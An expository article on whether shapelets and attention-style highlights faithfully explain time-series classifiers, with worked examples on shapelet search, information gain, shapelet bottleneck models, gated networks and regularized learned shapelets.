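# Shapelets and attention maps as explanations of time-series classifiers

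## What would count as explaining a time-series classifier?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat trace or the hourly temperature of a room. A multivariate time series contains several such sequences over the same time steps, and can be written as a table with V rows, one per variable (also called a channel), and T columns, one per time step. A time-series classifier learns from labeled examples to assign such a table one label from a fixed list. Many accurate classifiers are neural networks with a very large number of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a particular recording received its label. Researchers have therefore built methods to explain the decisions. One common method displays shapelets, which are short patterns typical of a class. Another displays attention maps, which plot the weights a network uses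 to mix parts of its input.

A convenient running example is BasicMotions, a small dataset that Bagnall, Dau and colleagues describe in *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018*. Four students wore a smart watch while standing, walking, running and playing badminton. The watch logged acceleration along three axes and rotation around three axes, ten times a second for ten seconds, so each recording is a table of 6 variables by 100 steps, or 600 numbers. There are 80 recordings, half for training and half for testing. A subsequence, or segment, is a run of consecutive steps in one or more variables. For example, steps 41 to 60 of the three acceleration variables form a two-second segment in which a player may have swung the racket.

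BasicMotions belongs to the UEA archive, a benchmark collection that began in 2018 with 30 multivariate datasets. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues enlarged it to 133 in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026). The older UCR archive, for single-variable series, started with 16 datasets in 2002. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) presents its expansion to 128.

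Middlehurst and colleagues call the BasicMotions problem trivial for the vast majority of algorithms and leave it out of their recommended core set. They list published test accuracies for six classifiers of quite different design, and five of the six reach 100%. This makes it hard to infer how a model works from its accuracy. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset need not have learned the process that produced the labels, because many different functions can fit the same examples.

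### Three questions behind one highlighted segment

Picture a figure of one badminton recording, with its six traces stacked and steps 41 to 60 of the acceleration traces coloured red. A reader could take the red band as an answer to any of these:

- **The data question:** which segments differ between the classes in the recordings?
- **The model question:** which segments does this classifier's output depend on?
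- **The expert question:** which segments would someone who knows the activity point to?

Answering the data question requires labelled recordings but no classifier. The model question is about one trained function, and the direct way to investigate it is to change the input and observe the output. Answering the expert question requires only knowledge of badminton.

The questions are easy to confuse because their answers often coincide. Suppose the students made all the badminton recordings with a second watch, and one of its rotation sensors reads 0.3 units too high at every step. On the first watch, the same variable averages about zero. Both the burst of acceleration during a swing and the constant offset in the rotation variable now distinguish badminton from the other classes. Classifier A averages that rotation variable over the 100 steps and outputs "badminton" whenever the mean exceeds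 0.15. Classifier B outputs "badminton" when it detects the burst. If the test recordings come from the same two watches, both classifiers identify every badminton recording.

The questions have different answers for classifier A. The classes differ in both the burst and the whole rotation trace, but A's output depends only on the rotation trace, and the coach points only to the burst. A figure with the burst in red would correctly show a difference between the classes and satisfy the coach, but it would be wrong about what A uses. Shifting the rotation variable exposes the error. Subtracting 0.3 from it in a badminton recording changes A's answer but not B's, and adding 0.3 to it in a walking recording makes A label the recording badminton. A third classifier that began by subtracting each variable's mean could not use the offset, even though the offset would still be in the data.

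A model can also depend on a variable that does not differ between classes. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a two-feature example that is easy to adapt to sensors. Let z be the signal that determines the class, and let η be a disturbance unrelated to it, such as the shaking of a loose strap. One sensor records x₁ = z + η and another records x₂ = η. The classes do not differ in x₂, yet a classifier that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly, and its output changes whenever x₂ changes on its own. Variables like x₂ are called suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) summarises results showing that several popular attribution methods, which score each input feature by its contribution to a prediction, systematically give suppressors non-zero importance.

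The suppressor paper tentatively requires an important feature to have a statistical association with the label, so by that standard any nonzero score on x₂ is a mistake. But x₂ should get a nonzero score if the reader wants to know what the classifier's output depends on. Chen, Janizek and colleagues discuss the same choice in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) for Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among the features. They argue that the choice depends on the application, using credit scoring and biological discovery as examples. A refused loan applicant needs to know what the lender's model responded to, whereas a biologist mostly wants to learn about the organism and uses the model as a tool for doing so.

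The faulty watch is invented, but classifiers do rely on cues of this kind. Such a cue is usually called a shortcut, an unintended feature that goes with the label in the training data. Relying on one is also called "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, seemed to understand language but was reading its questioners' faces. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025), Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues planted a shortcut on purpose by adding a small spike to the start of every training series of one class, leaving the test series unchanged. On GunPoint, a two-class dataset of hand movements, a convolutional network's test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, about chance. Of 40 UCR datasets, 24 showed a clear effect. The other 16 did not, even though the spike always accompanied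 its class, making it a more consistent cue than most recording accidents would produce. A shortcut in the data is therefore not enough to show that a given model relies on it.

*Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) includes factory data with a misleading cue that was not added deliberately. The series come from a high-speed metal press, and the task is to tell defective production runs from normal ones. Production speed does not affect the quality of the parts, but it changes the shape of the series, and in the training data the normal and defective runs had different speeds. An expert marked the regions that vary with speed and should therefore not matter. A network trained on these data reached a test accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.95 for one trained on runs of equal speed, and an attribution method assigned much of the importance in the first network to two of the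 marked regions. Penalising the network for importance in part of the marked area raised accuracy to 0.78, but the new explanations still pointed to other wrong regions. Penalising the full area raised it to 0.82. Accuracy without the penalty varied considerably between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.14), so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Even so, the improvement on unconfounded test data is better evidence that the network had relied on production speed than the attributions alone.

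### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies just as well to sensor data, and it separates the expert question from the model question. Since no one can observe a "true reasoning process" directly, researchers mostly test the narrower question of whether an explanation correctly identifies what the output depends on. Faithfulness in this narrower sense is the standard for an answer to the model question.

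Plausibility has two meanings in the literature. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) uses it to mean persuasiveness, whether or not the model was correct or the explanation faithful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, ties it to human expectations, including what an expert would choose as the correct rationale. An explanation can be plausible in one sense but not the other, since a neat red band may persuade a layperson but not a badminton coach. Neither plausibility nor faithfulness measures whether a segment separates the classes in the data, which it may do perfectly even if the model ignores it.

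For classifier A, the red band over the swing is plausible but unfaithful. An engineer needs the faithful band, over the offset, because it reveals the faulty watch. That band would look absurd, so a developer who chose explanation methods by how sensible their figures looked would reject it. The 2020 paper on language models suggests that an explanation that is both plausible and unfaithful may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. One reason, in this example, is that the figure would reassure people about the classifier that will fail when the watch changes.

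### Local and global, built-in and post hoc

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the classifier labelled a particular recording badminton. A global explanation describes what the classifier treats as badminton across all recordings. According to *L2GTX* (2026), most explanation methods for time series are local and work on single time steps or predefined segments. L2GTX merges local explanations into class-level descriptions intended as global explanations, such as a rising trend over a certain interval or a pronounced peak. A classifier might rely on the swing in one badminton recording and on the offset in another where the player barely moved, so a figure of one recording would not show what the classifier relied on in the other.

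Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post hoc explanation is produced by a separate method applied to a finished model. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) sorts these methods into those that trace gradients back through the network, those that perturb the input, and those that fit a simpler model to imitate the original. A built-in explanation uses quantities from the model's own computation. The same paper calls models designed for this "inherently interpretable" and gives attention-based networks as an example. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "ante-hoc". A classifier that bases its decision on distances to shapelets also offers built-in explanations.

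Built-in explanations are attractive because they do not rely on a second method that could introduce its own errors. But even if a network computes a number, its output may not depend much on that number. Later layers may cancel it, or other parts of the network may carry the same information. The resulting picture, a trace with a coloured band, looks much the same whether the explanation is built in or produced by a second method.

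### Why a wrong highlight is hard to see

If a classifier labels a photograph "cat" and the heatmap highlights the grass, anyone can see that something is wrong, but a similar mistake is harder to spot when the heatmap is a red band over steps 30 to 45 of a gyroscope trace. Rojat and colleagues note that people immediately understand a photo or a text but are not used to seeing phenomena as signals that vary over time, and they infer that judging explanations by eye may be less useful for time series than for images. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) acknowledges that highlights can help where the waveforms are familiar, as in heart recordings, but warns that even domain experts may struggle with less intuitive signals.

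Readers may still feel that the highlights help. In a user study in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants said the explanation helped them understand the prediction in 86 of 200 cases with LIME and 82 of 200 with SHAP, two widely used post hoc methods. Without an explanation, they reported understanding the prediction in 7 of 200. These counts are self-reports, so they cannot show whether participants were right.

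Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). They generated random-looking curves of 200 steps and hid a 30-step peak or valley in each, which determined its class. Two hundred participants saw the curves with a heatmap and predicted a simulated AI's answers, first in 20 trials with feedback and then in 20 without. For one group, the heatmap covered the decisive region exactly. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the region by 85%, 70% or 55%.

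| Overlap of heatmap with decisive region | Mean accuracy in predicting the AI (chance = 0.50) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 |
| 85% | 0.625 |
| 70% | 0.544 |
| 55% | 0.525 |

The difference between the top two rows was statistically inconclusive, but the losses were clear in the 70% and 55% groups. Yet 40% and 37% of participants in those two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Correct heatmaps did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 23 people in that group who predicted at least 16 of the 20 test answers, only 12 could name the pattern behind those answers.

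Baer and colleagues designed the task so that prior knowledge could not help, and they used no real classifier, so the figures do not carry over to a cardiologist reading a heartbeat trace. They are more relevant to someone looking at six unlabelled motion channels. That reader risks being worse off with an explanation than without one, because, as *Sea-Net* (2026), a paper proposing a classifier with built-in explanations, cautions, people trust a model more when it shows an explanation.

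## How are shapelets found, and how does a classifier use them?

Ye and Keogh, in *Time Series Shapelets* (2009), introduced shapelets partly because of a weakness in the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new series the label of the most similar training series. That classifier was accurate and hard to beat, but people couldn't tell from it why a series had received its label. Their opening example is distinguishing stinging nettles from false nettles (*Verbena urticifolia*), which people often confuse. They converted the outline of each leaf into a series of numbers. Comparing whole outlines worked little better than guessing, because differences caused by insect bites and stem length outweighed the subtle differences between the species. They could tell the species apart by comparing only the short stretch of outline where the stem meets the leaf.

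### Searching for a pattern

To find such a stretch, Ye and Keogh's algorithm takes every subsequence of every training series, within a chosen range of lengths, as a candidate. It then computes the distance from each candidate S to each training series X. It lays S over the first steps of X, measures the Euclidean distance between the two, moves S one step along and repeats this until S reaches the end. The smallest of these values is the distance from S to X:

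d(S, X) = minᵢ √[(s₁ − xᵢ)² + (s₂ − xᵢ₊₁)² + …]

Here i is the starting position, and the sum runs over all the values in S. For example, let S = (0, 2, 0) and X = (0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0, 1). The four possible starting positions give distances of 2.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.24. The distance from S to X is therefore 0.5, and steps 2 to 4 of X are the best-fit subsequence.

A useful candidate lies close to most series of one class and far from most series of the other. Ye and Keogh measure this with information gain. Suppose a candidate's distances to four series of class A are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5, and its distances to four series of class B are 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7. A threshold divides the eight series into a near group and a far group. The entropy of a group with class shares p and q is

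H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

which is 0 bits if the group contains one class and 1 bit if it is an even mixture. The information gain is the drop in entropy that the division produces, with each group weighted by its size:

Gain = H(all) − (n₁/n) · H(near) − (n₂/n) · H(far)

With the threshold at 0.75, the near group holds three A's and has an entropy of 0. The far group holds one A and four B's, so its entropy is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.722. The gain is 1 − (3/8)(0) − (5/8)(0.722) = 0.549 bits. The gain cannot change between two neighbouring distances, so the algorithm only has to test the midpoints:

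| Threshold | Near group | Far group | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 A | 3 A, 4 B | 0.14 |
| 0.55 | 2 A | 2 A, 4 B | 0.31 |
| **0.75** | 3 A | 1 A, 4 B | **0.55** |
| 1.05 | 3 A, 1 B | 1 A, 3 B | 0.19 |
| 1.30 | 3 A, 2 B | 1 A, 2 B | 0.05 |
| 1.45 | 3 A, 3 B | 1 A, 1 B | 0.00 |
| 1.60 | 4 A, 3 B | 1 B | 0.14 |

This candidate therefore scores 0.55. (Ye and Keogh use natural logarithms in their worked example, so their gain of 0.4228 equals 0.61 bits.) The highest-scoring candidate becomes the shapelet and keeps its best threshold. For the leaves, the threshold was 5.1, so an outline with any subsequence closer than that to the shapelet is classified as a false nettle.

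The search is slow. Trace, a dataset of 200 series with 275 steps each, has 7,480,200 candidates of three or more steps, and Ye and Keogh estimated that checking them all would take about three days. They found two shortcuts that do not change the result. The algorithm can stop computing a distance once the partial sum exceeds the smallest distance so far, and it can drop a candidate once even the best possible placement of the remaining series could not beat the best gain so far. Together, the shortcuts made the search about a thousand times faster on a dataset of simulated lightning signals.

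Many current programs sample candidates at random instead. *Shapelet based time series machine learning*, a guide to the open-source Python toolkit aeon, describes several such methods. The 40 training recordings of the BasicMotions dataset contain more than a million single-variable candidates of at least three steps. An older version of the guide samples 100 of them, keeps eight, and trains a classifier on each recording's distances to those eight. The classifier labels 95% of the test recordings correctly. Although the search examined only about one candidate in ten thousand, its top shapelet, which comes from a running recording, perfectly separates the ten running recordings in the training data from the other thirty. Its gain is 0.811 bits, the highest possible for that split.

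More than one candidate may separate the classes perfectly. Ye and Keogh note that ties are common in small datasets, and suggest choosing the longest candidate, the shortest, or the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A shapelet in a figure may therefore be one of many equally good patterns, and a different random sample or tie-breaking rule could have selected another.

A shapelet also shows what distinguishes a class, which may not be what is most typical of it. Ye and Keogh classified the outlines of heraldic shields by country. Someone asked to draw a Spanish shield would certainly include the right-angled corners at the top, but French shields have them too, so the algorithm used the semicircular base of the Spanish shields to tell the two apart.

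### From one pattern to a table of distances

Information gain measures how well a shapelet separates the classes in the data, since it depends only on the recordings and their labels. A shapelet can help explain a model once a classifier uses it. Ye and Keogh built decision trees in which every branching point has one shapelet and a distance threshold. A new series takes one branch if its distance to the shapelet is below the threshold and the other if not, until it reaches a label.

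Ye and Keogh's decision tree for GunPoint has a single branching point. Each series in the dataset records the hand of an actor who either draws a prop gun or mimes drawing one. The shapelet is a dip near the end of the series, and the tree labels a series "no gun" if it contains a close enough match. Ye and Keogh went back to the video and concluded that the dip occurs because an empty hand swings slightly too far as it drops to the actor's side, while a hand with a gun returns carefully to the holster. The tree classified 93.3% of the test series correctly.

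In *A Shapelet Transform for Time Series Classification*, Lines, Davis and colleagues (2012) separate the search for shapelets from the classifier. They collect the k best shapelets in one pass, discarding any that overlaps a better one from the same series. They then replace each series with its distances to those k shapelets. The result is a table with one row per series and one column per shapelet, which any standard classifier can learn from.

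Lines and colleagues' results on GunPoint also show that a small tree can leave out useful shapelets. Their five best shapelets closely match the dip that Ye and Keogh found, but their ten best include a second cluster from when the actor raises the arm. They tentatively attribute this cluster to the extra movements needed to lift the prop. Both parts of the movement distinguish the classes, but Ye and Keogh's tree uses only the distance to the dip.

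Separating the two steps also allowed more accurate classifiers. Lines and colleagues compared eight classifiers on 26 datasets. A linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted distances, had the best average rank (2.8), and the original shapelet tree came seventh (6.27). On GunPoint, the support vector machine reached 100% accuracy and their version of the tree 89.3%. Lines and colleagues concede that a tree is easier to understand. Le Naour, Agoua and colleagues (2023) say in *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes* that a shapelet method is interpretable, both for single decisions and as a whole, if its classifier is linear or a decision tree. Many shapelet classifiers do not meet this condition. aeon's shapelet transform classifier uses a rotation forest by default, which first combines the distances into new features. According to aeon's guide,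 this makes it hard to trace importance back to individual shapelets.

A decision tree's splits on distance are easy to put into words. If the tree split only on the shapelet in the worked example above, a series at distance 0.5 would get the explanation "class A because this pattern is present", where "present" means "closer than 0.75". The class A series at distance 1.5 would get the wrong label with an equally clear explanation, "class B because this pattern is absent". A linear classifier computes a score such as b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, where each d is a distance and each w a weight. If a weight is negative, a closer match raises the score. This classifier has no threshold for any single pattern, so anyone who describes a pattern as "present" has to choose a cutoff themselves.

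### Presence, absence and signed weights

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks*, designed a linear classifier whose terms are easier to put into words. Their Shapelet Bottleneck Model, or SBM, turns each smallest distance d into a presence score

p = exp(−(εd)²)

where ε controls how quickly the score falls and is 1 by default. A perfect match has a score of 1. At distances of 0.5, 1 and 2, the score falls to 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02. The score for class c is then a weighted sum over all the shapelets:

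r(c) = w(c,1) · p₁ + w(c,2) · p₂ + …

The softmax function turns these class scores into probabilities. Each shapelet belongs to one variable, and training adjusts its values along with the weights rather than copying them from a segment of the data.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the model with ECG200, a dataset of heartbeats that are either normal or show ischaemia (reduced blood flow to the heart). One shapelet, a rising trend, has a weight of +1.56 for "normal" and −1.56 for "ischaemia". Two others, one of them a falling trend, have weights of −1.15 and −1.10 for "normal" and +1.42 and +1.30 for "ischaemia". Wen and colleagues read these weights as rules: a normal heartbeat should include the rising pattern and exclude the other two, and an ischaemic heartbeat should do the reverse.

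Suppose a heartbeat has a presence score of 0.1 for the rising pattern and 0.8 for each of the other two. Leaving out the shapelets with small weights, the sums are:

- **Normal:** 1.56 × 0.1 − (1.15 + 1.10) × 0.8 = −1.64
- **Ischaemia:** −1.56 × 0.1 + (1.42 + 1.30) × 0.8 = 2.02

The softmax gives ischaemia a probability of 97.5%. Anyone with the trained model can repeat this calculation and see how much each pattern added to or subtracted from each score, which is an advantage over most neural networks.

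A pattern that is completely absent has a presence score of 0, so it adds nothing to any class, whatever its weight. A heartbeat with none of the patterns would score 0 for both classes and come out at 50% each. A missing pattern can help a class only because other classes don't get the points it would have given them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the most important shapelet for a class sometimes does not resemble that class at all, and the model gets the label right because the patterns of the other classes are missing. They saw this in one class of the BasicMotions dataset and found it more pronounced in datasets with only two classes.

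The full sum is also much longer than the one above. By default, the model learns ten shapelets for each variable at each of six lengths, from 5% to 80% of the series. For BasicMotions, it learns 360 shapelets, each with a separate weight for each of the four activities. A penalty in training pushes the weights towards zero, but on average over the 30 datasets of the original UEA archive, 41% of the weights remain larger than 0.1 in absolute value, and 2.6% are larger than 1. The figures that explain single decisions show only the top five shapelets.

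Wen and colleagues also tested faithfulness by setting one presence score at a time to zero, recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlating the falls with the weights. The correlation was positive on all 30 datasets and above 0.5 on most. Some agreement is expected by design, because the class scores are weighted sums of these same presence scores. The test also changes the presence scores rather than the recording, so it shows that the listed patterns affect the class scores, but not that any particular stretch of the recording does.

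### Handing hard cases to a deep network

The SBM is easier to read than a fully convolutional network (FCN), a standard deep model, but less accurate on average. Over the 30 datasets, it averaged 72.6% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for the FCN. Wen and colleagues point out that a presence score doesn't show when a pattern occurs or how often, and that shapelets may miss differences in frequency. They therefore combined the SBM with an FCN in a model called InterpGN, which averaged 76.0%.

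A gate value, η, sets the mixture. It measures how strongly the SBM favours one class. If the SBM's probabilities for the C classes are q₁, q₂ and so on, then

η = [C · (q₁² + q₂² + …) − 1] / (C − 1)

The value is 0 when all classes are equally probable and 1 when a single class has all the probability. With two classes, a 60–40 split gives 0.04, and the 97.5% probability in the ischaemia example gives 0.90. InterpGN multiplies the SBM's class scores by η and the deep network's by 1 − η, then adds them.

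The average gate value varies enormously between datasets:

| Dataset | SBM alone | FCN alone | InterpGN | Average η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpokenArabicDigits | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 0.96 |
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 91.3% | 88.9% | 90.9% | 0.65 |
| Heartbeat | 73.6% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 0.25 |
| SelfRegulationSCP2 | 52.2% | 57.7% | 58.0% | 0.04 |
| Handwriting | 35.7% | 61.2% | 61.2% | 0.02 |

On the Handwriting dataset, InterpGN's predictions come almost entirely from its deep network, so a figure of its shapelets would explain very little about those predictions.

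A user can set a cut-off for η above which the SBM decides alone. The default is 1, which η never exceeds, so the deep network contributes to practically every prediction in the main results. With a cut-off of 0.5, the SBM decides alone in a two-class problem whenever it gives one class a probability above about 85%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 reduces average accuracy by only 0.35 percentage points, probably because it removes the network only where the SBM already had the larger multiplier, and the network still contributes on hard recordings. For recordings above the cut-off, the weighted sum of presence scores fully determines the prediction, which justifies the small loss in accuracy.

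Wen and colleagues conclude that InterpGN preserves interpretability for most samples. The average gate value of about 0.44 under the default settings gives some reason to doubt this, although we cannot infer from an average over datasets what share of recordings lie above any given level. A high gate value also does not mean that the SBM is right. When Wen and colleagues replaced the FCN with PatchTST, a transformer network that processes a series in patches, the average gate value on the seven-class dataset PEMS-SF rose from 0.48 to 0.98, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 20.6%.

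### Placing the pattern on the recording

Researchers usually explain a single decision by drawing the shapelet over the recording where it fits best. The aeon guide does this for a GunPoint series, in which a 25-step shapelet fits best starting at step 39. A second plot shows the distance between the shapelet and the series at every possible starting position, which is lowest at step 39. Papers tend to print the first kind of plot, but the second is often more informative.

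The distances and the weighted sum are exact, but they do not establish that the coloured segment caused the decision, though readers of an overlay usually conclude this. In the basic transform and in the SBM, the classifier receives the smallest distance but not its location. If a badminton player's swing came two seconds later and all the smallest distances stayed the same, the coloured band would move by twenty steps but the class scores would not change. Some methods use more information. For example, aeon's random dilated shapelet transform also records where the best match starts and how many close matches there are.

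Repeated patterns are another problem. A runner's arm movement recurs every stride, so a running shapelet may fit several places almost equally well. Suppose its smallest distance is 0.40, at step 55, and its next smallest is 0.42, at step 15. In the SBM, the presence score is 0.85. If noise ruined the stride at step 55, the SBM would use the match at step 15, and the score would drop only to 0.84. The coloured stride was hardly necessary, even though its distance is the one in the sum. If the next smallest distance were 2.0, the same noise would reduce the score to 0.02. The overlay looks identical in both cases, but the plot of all the distances shows the difference.

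A shapelet has a best-fit position even in a series that contains nothing like it, because one of the distances must be the smallest. Plotting software can therefore place a badminton shapelet on a recording of someone standing still. If the smallest distance there is 2.0, a shapelet with a weight of 1.5 adds only 0.03 to the badminton score, yet its coloured segment can look as prominent as one that adds 1.4. *Shapelets*, a guide to another Python library, tslearn, treats a shapelet as present only if the distance is small enough. Lee, Lee and Lee (2026) object in *INSHAPE* that overlays often fit the individual series poorly. Printing the distance and the contribution next to each segment would remove much of this ambiguity. It would not help when a decision rests on a pattern's absence, because a pattern is absent only if it fails to match at every position, and no single segment can show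 that.

The location is even less informative for long shapelets. The longest ones in the SBM cover 80 of the 100 steps in a BasicMotions recording, so they can start at only 21 positions. The coloured band includes steps 21 to 80 wherever the shapelet fits best.

Most shapelet transforms in aeon also rescale each segment before matching, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The comparison then depends only on shape and ignores a constant offset like the faulty watch's. The plotting software also rescales the shapelet to fit the local level and spread of the recording, so a small movement and a large one can both appear to match it.

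Readers also decide what a shape means. Wen and colleagues trained the SBM to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of patients' records. They interpreted one explanation as showing that the patient died "due to" a falling heart rate, rising blood pressure and a drop in oxygen saturation. But the model had found segments that resembled patterns with positive weights for "did not survive", which doesn't establish what caused the death. Its predictions were right in 65.8% of cases on a sample with equal numbers of survivors and deaths.

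The older aeon guide has a clearer example, from BasicMotions. It plots a shapelet labelled "Badminton" and attributes its single large peak to the player drawing back a hand before hitting the shuttlecock, a side-to-side movement along the x-axis. The program's output just above the plot lists the shapelet's class as "standing" and its channel as 1, but the x-axis is channel 0. After rescaling, a small movement by a student standing still can have a peak as tall as one from a racket stroke.

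## What changes when shapelets are learned or span several variables?

The original methods copy every shapelet from a real recording, whereas the Shapelet Bottleneck Model learns its shapelets during training. Josif Grabocka and three colleagues introduced this approach in 2014 as Learning Time-series Shapelets (LTS). Its main advantage, according to the summary of their conference talk (VideoLectures, *Learning Time-Series Shapelets*), is that it finds near-optimal shapelets without trying out large numbers of candidates. LTS also ranked significantly better than 13 other methods over 28 datasets.

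### Shapelets as parameters

LTS starts with averages of similar training segments as its shapelets, then learns their values together with the weights of its classifier, a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability). Each training step slightly adjusts the shapelet values and the weights to reduce the prediction error.

To find that direction, LTS needs the rate at which the distance changes with each shapelet value. At a fixed position this is easy. If D is the mean squared difference between a shapelet s of length L and a segment x, the rate for the first value is (2/L)(s₁ − x₁), and likewise for the others. The smallest D over all positions is more awkward, since a small change in the shapelet can make the best fit jump to another part of the series. LTS therefore uses a soft minimum:

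M = (D₁e^(−αD₁) + D₂e^(−αD₂) + …) / (e^(−αD₁) + e^(−αD₂) + …)

This is a weighted average of the distances at all positions. Smaller distances get more weight, and the constant α sets how much more. For the shapelet (0, 2, 0) and the series (0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0, 1) from the previous section, the mean squared differences at the four positions are 2.08, 0.08, 2.08 and 1.67. With α = 1, M is 0.67, and most of that comes from the three poor matches. With α = 5, M is 0.084, very close to the true minimum of 0.083. So an overlay of the best-fit subsequence shows what the classifier received only if α is large. Kidger, Morrill and Lyons (2020), in *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series*, consider the soft minimum unnecessary, because the ordinary minimum already has a derivative almost everywhere.

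The best fit in this example is (0, 1.5, 0). If a smaller distance would improve the prediction for this series, training lowers the shapelet's middle value from 2 towards 1.5. If a larger distance would help, training raises the value, and the shapelet moves away from the data.

### Why the result need not resemble any segment

The prediction error depends on how well the distances separate the classes. It does not matter whether any of the distances is small. Suppose every series is flat except for one peak, with a height of 1.5 in class A and 1 in class B, and the shapelet is (0, h, 0):

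| Height h of the shapelet's peak | Squared distance to class A | Squared distance to class B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 16 | 3.75 |

The gap equals h − 1.25, so it grows as the peak gets taller. LTS also penalises large classifier weights, and a wider gap lets a smaller weight separate the classes equally well. Training can therefore favour a peak more than three times as tall as any in the data. The classifier would still be accurate, but explaining a decision as "class A because this pattern is present" would be wrong, because no series contains the pattern and class A series are only closer to it than the others are.

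The Shapelet Bottleneck Model is less prone to this problem. At a squared distance of 12.25, its presence score is about 0.000005. A shapelet that far from every series would add practically nothing to any class, so any shapelet that influences the classification must lie fairly close to some of the data.

Kidger and colleagues show what can happen without such a safeguard. They used the PenDigits dataset, which records the horizontal and vertical position of a pen at eight points as someone writes a digit. They trained shapelets in the standard way, picked the most important one for each digit and drew it over the most similar training example. The digits 0 and 1 had the same shapelet. For 1, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the most similar example was a different digit. Only the shapelets for 3 and 4 seemed to capture anything distinctive, and the rest looked like little more than noise. Test accuracy was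 still 97.5%, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the classifier's performance.

### Keeping learned shapelets close to the data

In *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization*, Wang, Emonet and colleagues (2019) add a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish shapelets from real training segments. Training alternates between improving the classifier, improving the discriminator and changing the shapelets so that the discriminator classifies them as real. On the Wine dataset, a shapelet that looked very different from the data after 20 rounds of training looked realistic after 8,000.

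Wang and colleagues call this a soft constraint. The discriminator learns what segments look like in general, so a shapelet can pass without lying close to any particular segment. The evidence that the shapelets resemble the data better is mostly visual. Plots of the three most influential shapelets on each of nine datasets show a much closer fit than with LTS. Over 85 datasets, the new model's average accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.77 for LTS and 0.80 for the same network without the discriminator. In the paper's opening figure, which illustrates a decision on the two-class dataset Herring, the new shapelets follow the series better than those of LTS. But the new model labels only 56% of Herring's test series correctly, compared with 62.5% for LTS.

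Kidger and colleagues propose a simpler remedy. They add a penalty to the prediction error:

γ · (distance from shapelet 1 to its nearest training series + the same for shapelet 2 + …)

A penalty now keeps each shapelet near at least one real segment. Every digit in PenDigits had its own most important shapelet, and each lay close to an example of the right digit. The shapelets for 5 and 6 looked alike but ran in opposite directions, because people tend to draw the loops of these digits in opposite directions. Accuracy was 97.3%, practically the same as before. But the new model also learned the length of each shapelet and a weight for each variable, so these results may not be due to the penalty alone.

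The penalty does not guarantee a close match. Kidger and colleagues lowered γ from 0.001 until test accuracy stopped improving, and settled on 0.0001, which prioritizes accuracy over resemblance. The penalty also uses the model's own weighted distance. In a variable with a weight near zero, the shapelet can take almost any shape with little effect on the penalty, so its trace in a figure may mean nothing.

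Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Kernels Can Be the Best Shapelets*, apply a similar penalty to a convolutional network, which slides short lists of weights, called kernels, along the series. At each position, the network multiplies the kernel s by the segment x value by value and adds up the products. This sum, s · x, is closely related to the squared distance:

‖s − x‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖x‖² − 2(s · x)

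Here ‖s‖² is the sum of the squared values of s. ShapeConv, a layer by Qu and colleagues, adds the two missing terms so that the kernel works exactly like a shapelet.

The extra terms matter for explanations because, without them, a kernel may respond most strongly to a segment that it does not resemble. For example, the kernel (0, 2, 0) gives a sum of products of 3 with the small peak (0, 1.5, 0) and 8 with the flat segment (4, 4, 4), although its squared distance is 0.25 from the peak and 36 from the flat segment. Wang and colleagues' classifier uses the plain sum of products, so this can happen there even when a kernel looks realistic. In ShapeConv, the strongest response always comes from the closest segment.

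ShapeConv's shaping penalty is the average squared distance between each kernel and its nearest segment in the data. Another penalty discourages kernels from becoming alike. Each kernel starts as an average of many segments from one class and one part of the series. Starting from random kernels instead worsened ShapeConv's average rank among the methods compared from 2.4 to 7.2 on 25 datasets.

Qu and colleagues also trained ShapeConv on GunPoint without the shaping penalty. As expected, the kernels no longer matched the series. According to SHAP, the network trained with the penalty was sensitive both to the actor drawing the gun and to its return to the holster, while the network trained without it relied mainly on the draw. The penalty had produced a different classifier, so that classifier's shapelets cannot explain the network trained without the penalty.

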